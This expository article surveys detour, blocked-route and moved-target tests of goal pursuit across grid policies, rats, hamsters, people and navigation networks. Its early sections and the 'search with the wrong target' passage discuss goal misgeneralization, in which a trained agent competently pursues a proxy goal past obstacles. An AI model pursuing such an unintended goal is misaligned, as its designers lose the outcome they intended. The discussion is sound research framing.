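# Detour, Perturbation and Replanning Tests of Goal Pursuit in Trained Agents

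## The four manipulations and what each can tell apart

Detour and perturbation tests check whether an agent that has learned to reach a place still gets there when the experimenter changes the surroundings or pushes it off course. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a computer program. It may have learned to pursue the place, or it may have learned a set of responses that happens to end there, and its behavior looks the same either way as long as nothing changes.

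The idea goes back at least to 1890, when William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet in *The Principles of Psychology*. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings stay pressed against it forever, even though they could reach the magnet by going a short way around the card's edge. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way around. Air bubbles and a frog differ in the same way under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles lodge against the glass, while the frog explores, swims back down and comes out beneath the rim. James called this "the fixed end, the varying means", and took it as the mark by which people tell a mind from a mechanism.

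He also reported a case that is awkward for the criterion. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord, and James declined to judge whether they had reasoned well. The behavior could equally show that fairly simple wiring can vary its means, at least when only one circumstance changes, which would make passing such a test weaker evidence of purpose.

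### Terms

Many of the artificial agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Training produces a policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. The training distribution is the set of situations that training presents and how often each occurs. A reactive policy picks each action from the current observation, without searching ahead or storing a plan. Replanning means choosing a new way to reach the same target after the old one stops working.

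The intended goal is what the designers meant the reward to make the agent pursue. A proxy goal is one that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the agent appears to pursue instead. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two conditions for this to happen. Some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not later, and training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the algorithm tends to memorize action sequences. Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of the proxy goal in conditions where it no longer coincides with the intended one. Capability failure is incompetent behaviour in new conditions, such as getting stuck, that serves no evident goal.

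Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot through a landscape full of obstacles and collected repeated penalties, doing worse than if it had stood still. Under their definition of goal misgeneralization, the agent's behaviour must be consistent with a goal, but the agent need not represent that goal internally. The agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise, they count the failure as one of capability.

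### The four tests

A blocked-route test closes the route the agent has learned while another route stays open. Edward Tolman and other psychologists ran such tests on rats long before anyone trained a network. An added-obstacle test adds a barrier, object or hazard that was absent from training. A moved-target test changes the target's position before or during an episode (one run from start to finish). In a forced-deviation test, the tester overrides some of the agent's actions, so it must continue from a place it did not choose. The categories overlap, since a new wall across the usual route is both an added obstacle and a blocked route.

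Any of these tests provides weaker evidence if the agent can learn while taking it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a standard exercise, Sutton's blocking maze, in which the opening in a wall moves from column eight to column zero after 1,000 steps, without notice. The agents keep learning throughout, so one that eventually gets through the new opening may have relearned the route by trial and error. Only its first attempts after the change are evidence of what it knew before.

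Success rate alone can also mislead, because an agent whose path never meets the block has not been tested on it. *MemTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated environments with a memory of earlier demonstrations, therefore counts how often an agent tries to enter a blocked cell and how often it then completes the task. This recovery rate was only around 30% for two of the memory designs it compares, even though one of them had the higher overall success rate on blocked routes.

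### Four policies on one grid

Take a grid seven squares wide and seven high, with no walls during training. Columns run from left to right and rows from bottom to top. The agent always starts in column 1, row 3, and the target always stands in column 7, row 4. Each move goes one square right, left, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Four very different policies make the same seven-step trip, six squares right and one up:

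- The action list holds those seven actions and plays them off in order. It uses no observation at all.
- The lookup table holds one action for every square: right in columns 1 to 6, and in column 7 whichever of up or down leads to row 4. Its only input is the agent's own position.
- The compass takes in the target's position and the neighbouring squares. It makes any open step that reduces the distance to the target, counted in squares across plus squares up or down, and prefers a sideways step when there is a choice. If no open step reduces the distance, it stays put.
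- The search has the whole grid as input, walls included. Before every step it works out a shortest open path to the target, again with sideways steps first, and takes the first step of that path.

Engineers call the action list open-loop control. The other three are closed-loop because each responds to where the agent actually is. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists robustness to disturbances as a main advantage of closed-loop control.

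We apply the four manipulations one at a time. The blocked-route test puts a wall in column 4, row 3. The moved-target test moves the target to column 2, row 7 before the start. The forced deviation replaces the agent's third and fourth actions with two steps down. The added obstacle is a U-shaped barrier that opens towards the agent. Its back wall runs along column 5 from row 2 to row 5, and its arms run along rows 2 and 5 back to column 3.

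| Test | Action list | Lookup table | Compass | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deviation | Fails: stops in column 5, row 2 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Blocked route | Fails: stops four squares short | Fails: pushes against the wall | Passes in seven steps | Passes in seven steps |
| Moved target | Fails: goes to the old place | Fails: goes to the old place | Passes | Passes |
| Added U-shaped barrier | Fails: stops inside the U | Fails: pushes against the back wall | Fails: stops inside the U | Passes in eleven steps |

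Forced deviation rules out only the action list. It tests whether behaviour depends on the agent's position, so a lookup table with no target in it can pass if it has a sensible entry for every square. A policy that saw a single route in training would have no sensible entries off that route. Langosco and colleagues include such a case in a small gridworld, where a policy that has memorized one path from start to goal gets stuck once they move the start.

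The compass passes the blocked-route test because of the layout. The closed square is one row below the target's row, so a step up still brings the compass closer to the target. If the start and target had been in the same row, one closed square between them would have stopped it. A report that an agent "found another way" therefore means little unless we know whether that way ever led away from the target.

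### Moving away from the target

Inside the U-shaped barrier, the compass moves right until it meets the back wall, takes one step up, and halts in column 4, row 4. It is then three squares from the target, ignoring walls, and every open step would increase that distance. The search never enters the pocket on its own. Placing it there makes the contrast clearer, because it needs eleven steps to get out and around the barrier, and the first four increase its distance from the target from three squares to seven.

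An agent that only follows a compass towards its goal can get stuck behind obstacles. Roboticists know this problem from potential field methods, in which an artificial force pulls the robot towards the goal and others push it away from obstacles. The robot stops where the forces balance, and Gammelli and colleagues give the U-shaped trap as a standard example. Trained networks can show a related weakness. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) trained a reactive navigation policy on maps from several generators, with laser range readings and a few numbers as input. The policy learned to avoid collisions but ran out of time on 19.1% of mazes, which the paper attributes to an inability to commit to long detours when the direct path is closed. Adding a memory layer raised success by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly on mazes, but it gave no improvement once the policy also received directions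 from a conventional search algorithm.

Wolfgang Köhler used the same geometry on animals. According to *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017), he valued detours that begin with a move away from the goal because he thought they could show whether the animal had worked out its route beforehand. He also saw that an animal can get round a fence by luck, when it gives up, wanders past the end of the barrier and sees the food again. To distinguish the two, he looked at the shape of the path. An animal that has worked out the route follows it in one continuous movement, while one that gets there by luck zigzags in front of the barrier and moves smoothly only at the end.

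An agent that always heads straight for the goal, with some randomness added to its steps, will eventually get out of a U-shaped barrier. A tester who records only arrivals would credit it with a detour, so it is still worth recording more than that. An agent can also score well without a map. Kabadayi and colleagues describe robots that detected a goal behind a barrier, then had to turn away and choose among four compartments, two of which led to it. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly, compared with about 12 expected by chance. They had no preprogrammed map and no internal representation of where the goal was, and relied instead on sensory feedback and the physical constraints of the setup. Chickens do about as well on the same task, but their score doesn't show whether they solve it the same way.

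### A search with the wrong target

Each of the four policies has either the right target or none. A fifth policy could search properly but always head for column 7, row 4, regardless of what is there. In training the target was always on that square, so the reward never penalized this. When the target is moved, this policy walks to the empty square, just as the lookup table does. The moved-target test therefore shows where the agent goes but shows little about how it would handle problems on the way.

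Moving the target and adding the U-shaped barrier makes the two agents fail in different ways. The lookup table pushes against the back wall, which is a capability failure. The misdirected search goes round the barrier in eleven steps and reaches an empty square, so it has pursued a proxy goal past an obstacle it had never met. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out why this difference matters when repairing such an agent. A better model of how the world responds to actions would probably reduce capability failures, but if the agent plans towards the wrong goal, the better model could make it more effective at reaching that goal.

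### Imitating the search

A compass can be cleanly distinguished from search only if the compass measures distance as if the walls were not there. The wavefront planner, one of the remedies that Gammelli and colleagues describe for the U-shaped trap, spreads a value outward from the goal across the open squares, so that each square's value reflects the route around the walls. The robot then only has to step to a neighbouring square with a lower value, so when it acts it is again a compass, but one whose distance measure accounts for the walls.

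A network could learn such distances in training. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a U-shaped maze, using 2,336 pairs of positions where heading straight for the goal conflicts with the shortest route. The distances learned by the paper's own method pointed towards a correct first move in 70.9% of the pairs, against 64.7% for the method it was compared with. These figures measure the learned distances rather than the agents' behaviour, and the distances were far from perfect. The results still show that learned distances can reflect the shape of obstacles without the agent searching a map when it chooses a move.

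The difficulty grows once training covers many wall layouts and the policy receives the walls as part of its input. With start and target fixed and open, the seven-by-seven grid allows 2 to the power of 47 arrangements of walls, about 140 trillion. No training run covers them all, so success on new layouts rules out plain memorization. But the policy could still have learned regularities about pockets, gaps and dead ends that lead it to the same moves a search would pick. The ideal case is a general policy, which *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) defines as one that can solve any solvable instance of a planning domain without search. Output alone would not distinguish such a policy from a search.

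Actual networks make errors, which testers can examine. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites results for three recurrent models (networks that process their own state repeatedly before answering) on 1,000 test mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The models reproduced the stored solution path exactly in 74.5%, 85.3% and 86.73% of the mazes. Either an imperfect search or a good imitation of one could produce scores like these.

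Larger mazes are harder to solve by only imitating search. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), an automated method for writing programs used maps of 20 by 20 squares to find breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start in order of distance. The program also worked on maps of 100 by 100. A network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, could not learn a good policy even on the small maps, so the comparison doesn't show how a competent network would have done on the larger ones. If a network succeeded on much larger mazes, that would be evidence that it searches, but failure would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a network can search and still run out of memory or steps.

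## Blocked routes in animals, from Tolman's rats to the Tartarus maze

The best-known blocked-route test comes from a 1930 paper by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, *"Insight" in Rats*. Their maze offered three paths from a junction to food. Path 1, the shortest, ran straight ahead. Path 2 looped to one side and rejoined path 1 before the food, so the two shared a final stretch. Path 3, the longest, looped to the other side and reached the food separately. Rats that had explored all three came to prefer the shortest path that was open.

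The experimenters then put a block in one of two places. A block on path 1, before path 2 rejoined it, closed only path 1 and left path 2 as the best route. A block on the stretch the two paths shared closed both. In either case, the rat ran down path 1, met the block, went back to the junction and had to choose between path 2 and path 3. It had preferred path 2 in the past. But when the block was on the shared stretch, path 2 led to the same block, so a rat that knew how the paths connected would take path 3.

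The measure is the rat's first choice after it meets the block. If it goes down path 2, meets the block again and then tries path 3, trial and error explains the switch. If it takes path 3 straight away, it must be using something it had already learned about the paths. Tolman later called such knowledge a cognitive map, an internal representation of places and their connections that an animal can use to work out new routes. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer) reports that Tolman accepted that a rat could learn to turn right at a certain spot as a simple response to a stimulus, but thought that only goal-directed behaviour could explain how quickly, and with how few errors, rats found the detours.

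A rat could still make the right choice with much less than a full map. Meeting the block may make it avoid the shared stretch, and it may then avoid path 2 as well, because path 2 always led to that stretch in training. The rat needs to have learned only that one link. The two blocks also stood at different distances from the junction, so a rat could learn to take path 3 whenever it had run further before meeting the block. It would need practice with both blocks to learn that rule, which is another reason to count only the first test.

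### New paths and separate experiences

Tolman and Honzik's rats chose among paths they had already run, but in 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish offered rats paths they had never seen. According to a researcher's account published by the radio station WVAS (2013), the rats practised one route to a treat for four nights. The experimenters then replaced the maze with another in which the familiar path was a dead end and new paths led off in different directions. The rats usually tried the familiar path first, and then had to pick a new one.

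The 1946 paper defined expectation by a test of this kind. Under that definition, a rat expects food at a place if, when it is hungry and its usual path is closed, it will run down the path that points directly at that place. This test is less demanding than the three-path maze, and the compass policy from the grid example would pass it.

The result is also less secure than its fame suggests. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, discusses follow-up studies that, to Kim's knowledge, no psychology textbook has mentioned. Students since the 1970s have therefore tended to assume that findings like Tolman's ended behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour through learned responses. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, describe the later evidence as mixed. Rats often need several exposures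 to a set of paths before they shift to the best shortcut, and they may not choose the best path when all the paths are new. People can also be poor at judging directions between places in walled mazes, which makes shortcuts hard to spot.

Norman Maier, a contemporary of Tolman, tested whether rats could reason, by which he meant combine two experiences that had never occurred together. Dewsbury (2000), in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*, describes Maier's three-table problem. Rats explored three tables joined by an elevated pathway and then ate on one of them. Maier placed them on another table and watched whether they went back to the food. They could do this, and he concluded that they reasoned. Later experiments showed how much this depended on what the rats had explored. Rats that saw two tables and the runway between them on each visit could solve the problem, but none that saw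 only one table and one runway a day did.

Chapuis, Durup and Thinus-Blanc (1987), in *The role of exploratory experience in a shortcut task by golden hamsters*, measured the effect of a single missing connection. They trained 46 hamsters for 64 trials over eight days on two separate pairs of tables, each pair joined by a runway. Then 26 of the hamsters made four runs along a new runway that linked the two pairs, while the other 20 did not. In the test, each hamster saw food on a goal table in one pair and started from a table in the other. The linking runs had not included either table. The hamster could take a longer familiar route, a new diagonal path or a new direct path.

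On the first test trial, 50% of the hamsters with linking experience took the direct path, against 15% of those without it. The four extra runs are unlikely to have simply made the first group readier to try a new runway, because the diagonal was just as new and nearly equal shares of the two groups chose it (15% and 10%). A day later, the shares taking the direct path had risen to 77% and 45%. A single test trial had brought the group without linking experience close to where the other group started, so even a second trial gives much weaker evidence of what an animal knew beforehand.

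### What else a detour can measure

Kabadayi and colleagues counted at least 127 studies, covering at least 96 species, in which animals had to take a detour to reach a visible goal. They found little agreement on what an animal needs to succeed. Some of these tasks mainly test whether the animal can resist going straight for the food.

The transparent cylinder task is the clearest example of how seeing food can make a detour harder. The animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in through one of the open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube of the same shape. The solution hasn't changed, but the animal can now see the food, and many animals bump into the wall in front of it. Researchers interpret this as a failure of inhibition, because the animal has already learned to reach in through an open end. Other detour tasks also become harder when the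 goal is easier to see or closer to the animal.

An animal can therefore fail a detour test even when it knows the route. It can also fail because it is inexperienced with glass, since animals rarely meet transparent barriers in nature and have to learn that they can't pass through them. Experiments on marmosets suggest that restraint and the ability to apply a learned solution to a new problem depend on different parts of the brain. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did badly with a transparent box, but overcame this after long practice with an opaque one. Those with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex had trouble applying the solution they had learned on the opaque box to the transparent one.

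Results from the cylinder task have also made comparisons between species look simpler than they are. A study of 36 species found that great apes did best and that absolute brain size predicted scores. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws later scored about as well as the apes, despite having far smaller brains. The number of neurons in the relevant part of the brain then seemed a better predictor, but parrots, which also have many neurons there, did poorly.

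To study route planning, experimenters hide the goal once the animal starts moving. Octopuses that saw food behind a barrier had to enter an opaque corridor and choose between two exits, and they succeeded about three times in four. Jumping spiders have chosen the correct pole of two to reach a distant goal that they could no longer see on the way. The animals may have planned these routes, though some researchers think they get there step by step, by following walls or scanning their surroundings. The robots in the four-compartment box showed that at least one of these tasks can be solved without a stored goal position.

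Rats give more direct evidence at junctions. They sometimes pause and look back and forth before choosing, a behaviour psychologists call vicarious trial and error. During these pauses, place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is at particular locations, represent future outcomes. The pausing happens mostly when the problem is new and disappears with repetition. Averaging over many trials therefore mixes choices the rat deliberated over with routine ones.

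Most detour studies repeat their trials, and many find that animals improve. Clark Hull, a leading behaviourist, explained this improvement without assuming that animals plan. In his account, each failed attempt weakens the animal's tendency to take the direct path, until the tendency to take the indirect path is stronger and the animal goes round. This fits gradual improvement better than the sudden jumps that sometimes follow a first success, and it doesn't explain animals that succeed from the start.

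Repetition can also turn a detour into a habit. Edward Thorndike found over a century ago that chickens which had used a detour for about 75 to 80 trials tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. Dogs have similar trouble, and they also detour less well when the experimenter closes a shortcut they are used to, while dingoes go round the barrier as efficiently as before. So a blocked-route test on a heavily trained animal partly measures how well the animal can drop a habit, and a failure doesn't show that it never knew another way.

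### Three ways to learn a route

Sutton's blocking maze, where the only opening in a wall closes and another appears elsewhere, is the simplest setting for comparing how different learners respond to a newly blocked route.

A model-free learner stores how good each action has been on each square and has no record of how the squares connect. In the common version called Q-learning, Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for taking action a on square s. After each step the agent corrects it:

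Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the square the agent has landed on, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and stepping through the opening has a stored value of 1. When the opening closes, the agent bumps into the wall and stays on the same square, where its best stored action is still the one that just failed. The update therefore lowers that action's value only to 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 1), or 0.95. Stepping aside and coming back has a stored value of 0.81, since it takes two extra steps. The value of going forward falls below that after five bumps, and the agent steps aside. But the best stored action on the next square is still to return to the closed opening, so the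 agent alternates between stepping aside and bumping into the wall until the lower values have spread over much of the maze.

A model-based learner keeps a map and searches it for a route. After finding an opening closed once, it can mark the change on its map and search again immediately. In Sutton's maze, the old map still has a solid wall where the new opening is, so the search finds no route and the agent has to explore. Tolman and Honzik's rats were in an easier position because they had already run path 3, so a map learned from that experience could include the detour.

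The successor representation lies between the two. For every pair of squares, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits counting for less. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each square to each other square in one step, the full table is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I stands for the visit to the starting square itself. The agent stores the reward R on each square separately and gets the value of a square by adding up expected visits multiplied by rewards:

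V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

If the reward moves, the agent can update every value by changing R, but if a path closes, M still contains the old trips through it until the agent corrects them by travelling. The agent can learn M with temporal-difference rules, which adjust each prediction towards the next one, much as Q-learning does. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) proposes that brains could use M to build model-based computation out of this simpler kind of learning.

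| Learner | What it stores | What happens at a new barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A value for each action on each square | The failed action loses value, and other squares follow as the agent revisits them |
| Successor representation | Expected future visits from each square to every other | The expected visits change gradually as the agent travels |
| Model-based | A map of open and closed squares | The map changes at once and the agent searches it again |

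### The Tartarus maze

De Cothi, Hugo Spiers and their colleagues compared all three learners with rats and people on the same series of barriers. Their Tartarus maze is a square platform of ten by ten removable tiles. Taking tiles away leaves gaps that the animal can't cross, and putting them back creates shortcuts. The goal is one unmarked tile that never moves, and a black curtain along one side is the only landmark. For the rats, the platform was two metres wide and the reward was chocolate milk. The experimenters also rubbed milk into the wells of the other tiles to make smell less useful as a guide.

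Nine rats and 18 people first learned to reach the goal with every tile in place. The rats needed 24 sessions on average, and the people, who used a virtual-reality headset, about 41 minutes. Both groups then faced the same 25 layouts, each of which blocked the direct way to the goal. Each layout had ten 45-second trials, each from a different starting tile. The required routes became more roundabout from the first trial to the tenth. In the human version, fog covered the floor so that people could see only the tiles next to them.

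Both species improved over the ten trials, even though the starting positions became harder. People reached the goal more often than rats overall and took more efficient routes, but rats did better on three of the layouts. The two species spent their time in similar parts of the maze, with a correlation of 0.67. On many layouts both reached the goal on the first trial, sometimes by a nearly optimal route. They had never seen these barriers before, so they were finding their way to a familiar place past new obstacles. But the milk stayed in that place throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the rats would have kept going there if the milk had moved.

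The simulated learners began with ideal values or a correct map for the open platform. The model-based agent updated its map from the tiles next to it and found the shortest route with the A* search algorithm. It reached the goal most often, and in the first five trials on a layout it beat both rats and people. The successor agent at first made errors like those of the model-free agent, but it learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. The model-free agent stayed in the same region when a barrier closed its learned route, and often failed if the way round led away from the goal. Its success rate fell over the ten trials as the routes grew longer.

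To find out which learner behaved most like the animals, de Cothi and colleagues made each one follow the real paths and calculated how probable it would have found every move. They adjusted the learning rate and discount factor for each person and each rat. The successor representation gave the best fit in both species:

| Measure | People | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood lead of successor over model-based | 538.2 | 225.2 |
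| Log-likelihood lead of successor over model-free | 1,911.1 | 842.0 |
| Trials that the successor agent explained best | 70% | 60% |

These leads are large because they add up over many moves. If the totals cover all 4,500 human trials and 2,250 rat trials, the lead over the model-based agent is a little over 0.1 per trial, which means the successor agent made a typical trial only about 11 to 13% more probable. The difference held across individuals.

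The researchers also ran each agent freely, 100 times for every rat and person, and compared the resulting paths. In overall directness and direction, the successor agent's routes were again the closest to those of both species. Compared tile by tile, people's individual routes were closer to the model-based agent's in the first five trials on a new layout and closer to the successor agent's in the last five. The analysis of single moves had favoured the successor agent throughout, so the two methods give different results for the early trials, which matter most for replanning.

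The model-based agent came closest to people in how often it reached the goal, but its choices along the way resembled theirs less, so comparing success rates alone would have led to a different conclusion. The agent also had a perfect memory for every tile it had seen. A rat that planned with a faulty or fading map might behave quite differently, and the comparison did not include an agent with that kind of map.

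The successor agent's good fit is also weaker evidence for a predictive map than it appears. Because the goal never moves, R stays fixed once the agent has learned it. Multiplying the agent's update rule for M by a fixed R gives the ordinary temporal-difference rule for learning one value per square, so an agent that stored only those values would make the same choices without a map. The study's model-free agent stores a separate value for every action and always assumes that the best stored action will come next, whereas the successor agent compares neighbouring squares and learns from the routes it has actually taken. These differences may account for much of the better fit. An experiment that moved the goal as well as the barriers would be a fairer test of the map, because storing visits and rewards separately helps only when the goal moves.

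The layouts included dead ends and barriers that wrapped around the goal, which were hard for the model-free agent. De Cothi and colleagues note that this kind of learner might do better on other layouts. They also gave every agent its exact position, while the rats had to work out theirs from the curtain. The models also leave out reasons a rat might have for taking a longer route, such as staying near the edge for safety.

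### People replanning after a block

Fakhari and colleagues reached a different conclusion about people. Their participants moved a marker around an on-screen grid of four by seven cells to reach a goal worth 100 points. Ten hidden obstacles blocked some moves, and certain cells carried hidden penalties, most of them random. The penalties often made the shortest path a bad one, and participants had to find the best path by experience.

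The first 120 trials were unpaid practice with changing starts and goals, and the next 20 were paid. After that, the experimenters blocked the best path in about a third of the trials. They had told participants that an accident might close a route, but participants discovered each closure only when they reached it. In the first experiment, the best remaining path then had an expected value of 48 points, compared with 36.8 for the shortest.

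Most people found the best remaining path. In the first experiment, 17 of 19 did so reliably. That path had a fixed penalty and the alternative was a gamble, so they might have preferred a sure thing. The second experiment therefore put random penalties on all the routes, and 27 of 36 people took the best detour, seven took the next best, and two did not replan. The third experiment varied the start and goal in the test as well, and five of 32 people who could find the best path when it was open failed to find the best detour.

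Unlike the first choice that Tolman and Honzik measured, these counts can reflect learning over repeated trials. In the first two experiments, the same combination of start, goal and block came up 13 times, and a participant passed by choosing the best detour at least ten times. A participant who got the first three wrong and the other ten right would still pass. The third experiment reduces this problem because each pair of start and goal had only two blocked trials.

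The team compared 12 models, including the three kinds of learner, simple rules of thumb and a blend of successor and model-based learning. They fitted the models to the practice trials, then used them unchanged to predict the test trials. On the practice trials, versions of the successor representation did well, alone or in the blend. On the test trials, the ordinary model-based learner did best in the second and third experiments. Its exceedance probability, the probability that it was more likely than its rivals to have produced people's choices, was 0.568 in the second and 1 in the third. In the first experiment, a successor model that looked for the shortest path did best, with an exceedance probability of 0.68.

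That first result needs care because two thirds of the test trials had no block, so a model can fit most of the data well and still be wrong about the move the test is meant to examine. At the block, the leading successor model did badly. It still gave a probability of 0.63 to moving into the closed path and only 0.08 to turning back, while the model-based learner gave 0.03 to trying the closed path again.

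The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. In the Tartarus maze, people had ten trials on every layout, and their routes looked model-based in the early trials but became more like the successor agent's in later ones. Fakhari and colleagues blocked a path only for single trials scattered among ordinary ones, which left little time to settle into a new routine. People may well search a mental map when a route has just closed, then rely on stored predictions once they have travelled the new route a few times. The evidence for such an early phase is weaker in rats.

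Some of Fakhari's participants also changed what they were pursuing. They had learned to avoid the penalties and chose the best path when it was open, but when it was blocked they took the shortest way to the goal and accepted the losses. Two people did this in the first experiment, and seven showed a similar pattern in the third. They may have forgotten where the penalties were, or stopped caring about them once their plan failed. They still reached the marked cell, so a record of arrivals alone would not show that they were no longer maximizing their points.

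## Navigation networks in shortcut and detour mazes

Researchers have also tested deep networks in mazes modelled on these animal experiments. The best-known results concern newly opened shortcuts, which are easy to confuse with detours. An agent can ignore a new shortcut and still arrive by the old route, but in a detour test that route is closed and the agent has to find another.

In the grid example, the compass takes a shortcut as soon as one opens towards the target. The lookup table keeps to its old squares. A search that plans on a remembered map also keeps to its old route until it observes the opening. An agent that takes a new shortcut must therefore have more than a stored route. But it may have only a target and a sense of direction, like the compass, and could get stuck where the compass does.

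### An agent with grid-like units

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained their agent in two stages. They first taught a recurrent network to track its position in a square arena from its speed and turning, giving it the correct position as feedback at every step. After 15 seconds of simulated movement, its estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

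About a quarter of the units in one layer came to resemble grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that each fire at many places in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The spacing of the pattern varied from unit to unit. According to one theory, an animal can work out the direction and distance to a remembered place by comparing its grid cells' current activity with their activity at that place.

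A corridor of numbered squares shows how this could work. Suppose one group of cells repeats its activity every three squares and another every four. Dividing 7 by three and four leaves remainders of 1 and 3, and dividing 10 leaves 1 and 2. Going from square 7 to a goal on square 10 therefore means a change of 0 in the three-square cycle and −1 in the four-square cycle. The only move of six squares or fewer that fits both changes is three squares forward.

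In the second stage, the researchers built this network into a larger agent and trained it by reinforcement learning. The agent saw a maze through first-person images and earned 10 points each time it reached the goal. It then reappeared elsewhere and had to find its way back. Each time it arrived, it stored the activity of the layer with the grid-like units as a code for the goal. The part of the agent that chose actions then received this goal code, the code for the current position and the camera image.

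Banino and colleagues compared it mainly with two other agents. One received its exact position from simulated place cells. The other used A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had no position signal.

To test directly what the agent was pursuing, the researchers let it reach an unmarked goal in an open arena six times, then replaced its stored goal code with the code from another place it had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although no goal was there, so changing the stored code was enough to change the agent's destination.

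This reverses the moved-target test, since the goal stayed put and the agent's record of it changed. The arena had no inner walls, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have gone round a barrier to reach the false goal. Repeating it in a maze with a kind of obstacle the agent has never met would come close to testing whether it keeps pursuing a proxy goal when its path is blocked.

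### Doors that open and doors that close

The first shortcut maze was a straightened version of Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish's maze, with five parallel corridors between the start and the goal. At the beginning of each episode, only the door to the fifth corridor was open. When the agent reached the goal, all five doors opened and it went back to the start. The agents had trained in other mazes, and the researchers froze their weights during the test to prevent further training.

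The grid-cell agent mostly used the doors on the most direct routes. *Supplemental Information for Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) reports that it averaged 124.1 points per 90-second episode, or about 12 arrivals. The place-cell and A3C agents averaged 60.9 and 59.7, or about six. An agent with frozen weights can still learn within an episode, because its recurrent memory carries information from one trip to the next. These scores therefore combine the first choice after the doors opened with many later ones.

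The second maze tested whether an agent would enter a space it had never seen. Three corridors led from a central room to each side, and the goal was at the bottom left or bottom right. The shortest corridor on each side stayed closed at both ends throughout training, so the agent could not see inside. Only one of the other two was open at a time, and which one changed at random each time the agent reached the goal. In the test, every corridor opened after the agent had reached the goal once. The grid-cell agent used the unexplored corridor. The place-cell agent had done about as well in training, but it kept to the longer routes it had learned.

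Both agents had trained with doors that opened and closed, so experience with doors alone can't explain the difference, and neither maze tested an unfamiliar kind of barrier. The layout of the first maze was new to the agents, while in the second only the inside of the shortest corridor was new. Both shortcuts led roughly towards the goal, so an agent that knows the goal's direction and can steer through a visible opening would take them without planning a route. Banino and colleagues similarly describe their agent as combining navigation by a goal vector with a way of avoiding barriers.

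Their nearest equivalent to a blocked-route test was one of the training environments. Every episode took place in a newly generated maze of several rooms, and the doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal. The route from the previous trip could therefore be closed on the next. The researchers also used a version without changing doors, and had a professional video game player try both:

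| Average score per episode | Grid-cell agent | Place-cell agent | A3C agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms without changing doors | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261.0 |
| Rooms with changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |

The grid-cell agent scored 18% lower with the changing doors, while the place-cell and A3C agents scored about 65% lower. The human's score fell only 8%, after far less practice in these mazes than the agents had. This is reasonable evidence that the grid-cell agent could cope with closures. But the scores cover whole episodes, including the first search for the goal, and a change of doors could open a better route as well as close one, so the scores don't show what the agent did when it found its usual door shut. Training had also prepared the agent for exactly this kind of change.

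The grid-cell agent also did well in larger mazes of the same type, though the doors were still familiar. With their weights frozen, the agents moved from mazes of 11 by 11 squares to mazes of 11 by 17, where episodes lasted 210 seconds. The grid-cell agent averaged 366.5 points, compared with 175.7 for the place-cell agent and 219.4 for A3C.

Banino and colleagues tested how much the grid-like units mattered by silencing a quarter of the units in the stored goal code. The agent averaged 126.1 points when they silenced the most grid-like quarter and 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter. Silencing units that were active in several patches but lacked the grid pattern gave almost the same score as the random choice, 151.7. The grid-like units therefore mattered more than the others, but silencing them lowered the score by only about 17% relative to random silencing. The researchers suggest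 that the effect was mild because they had trained this agent with parts of its goal code missing, which gave it a chance to adapt.

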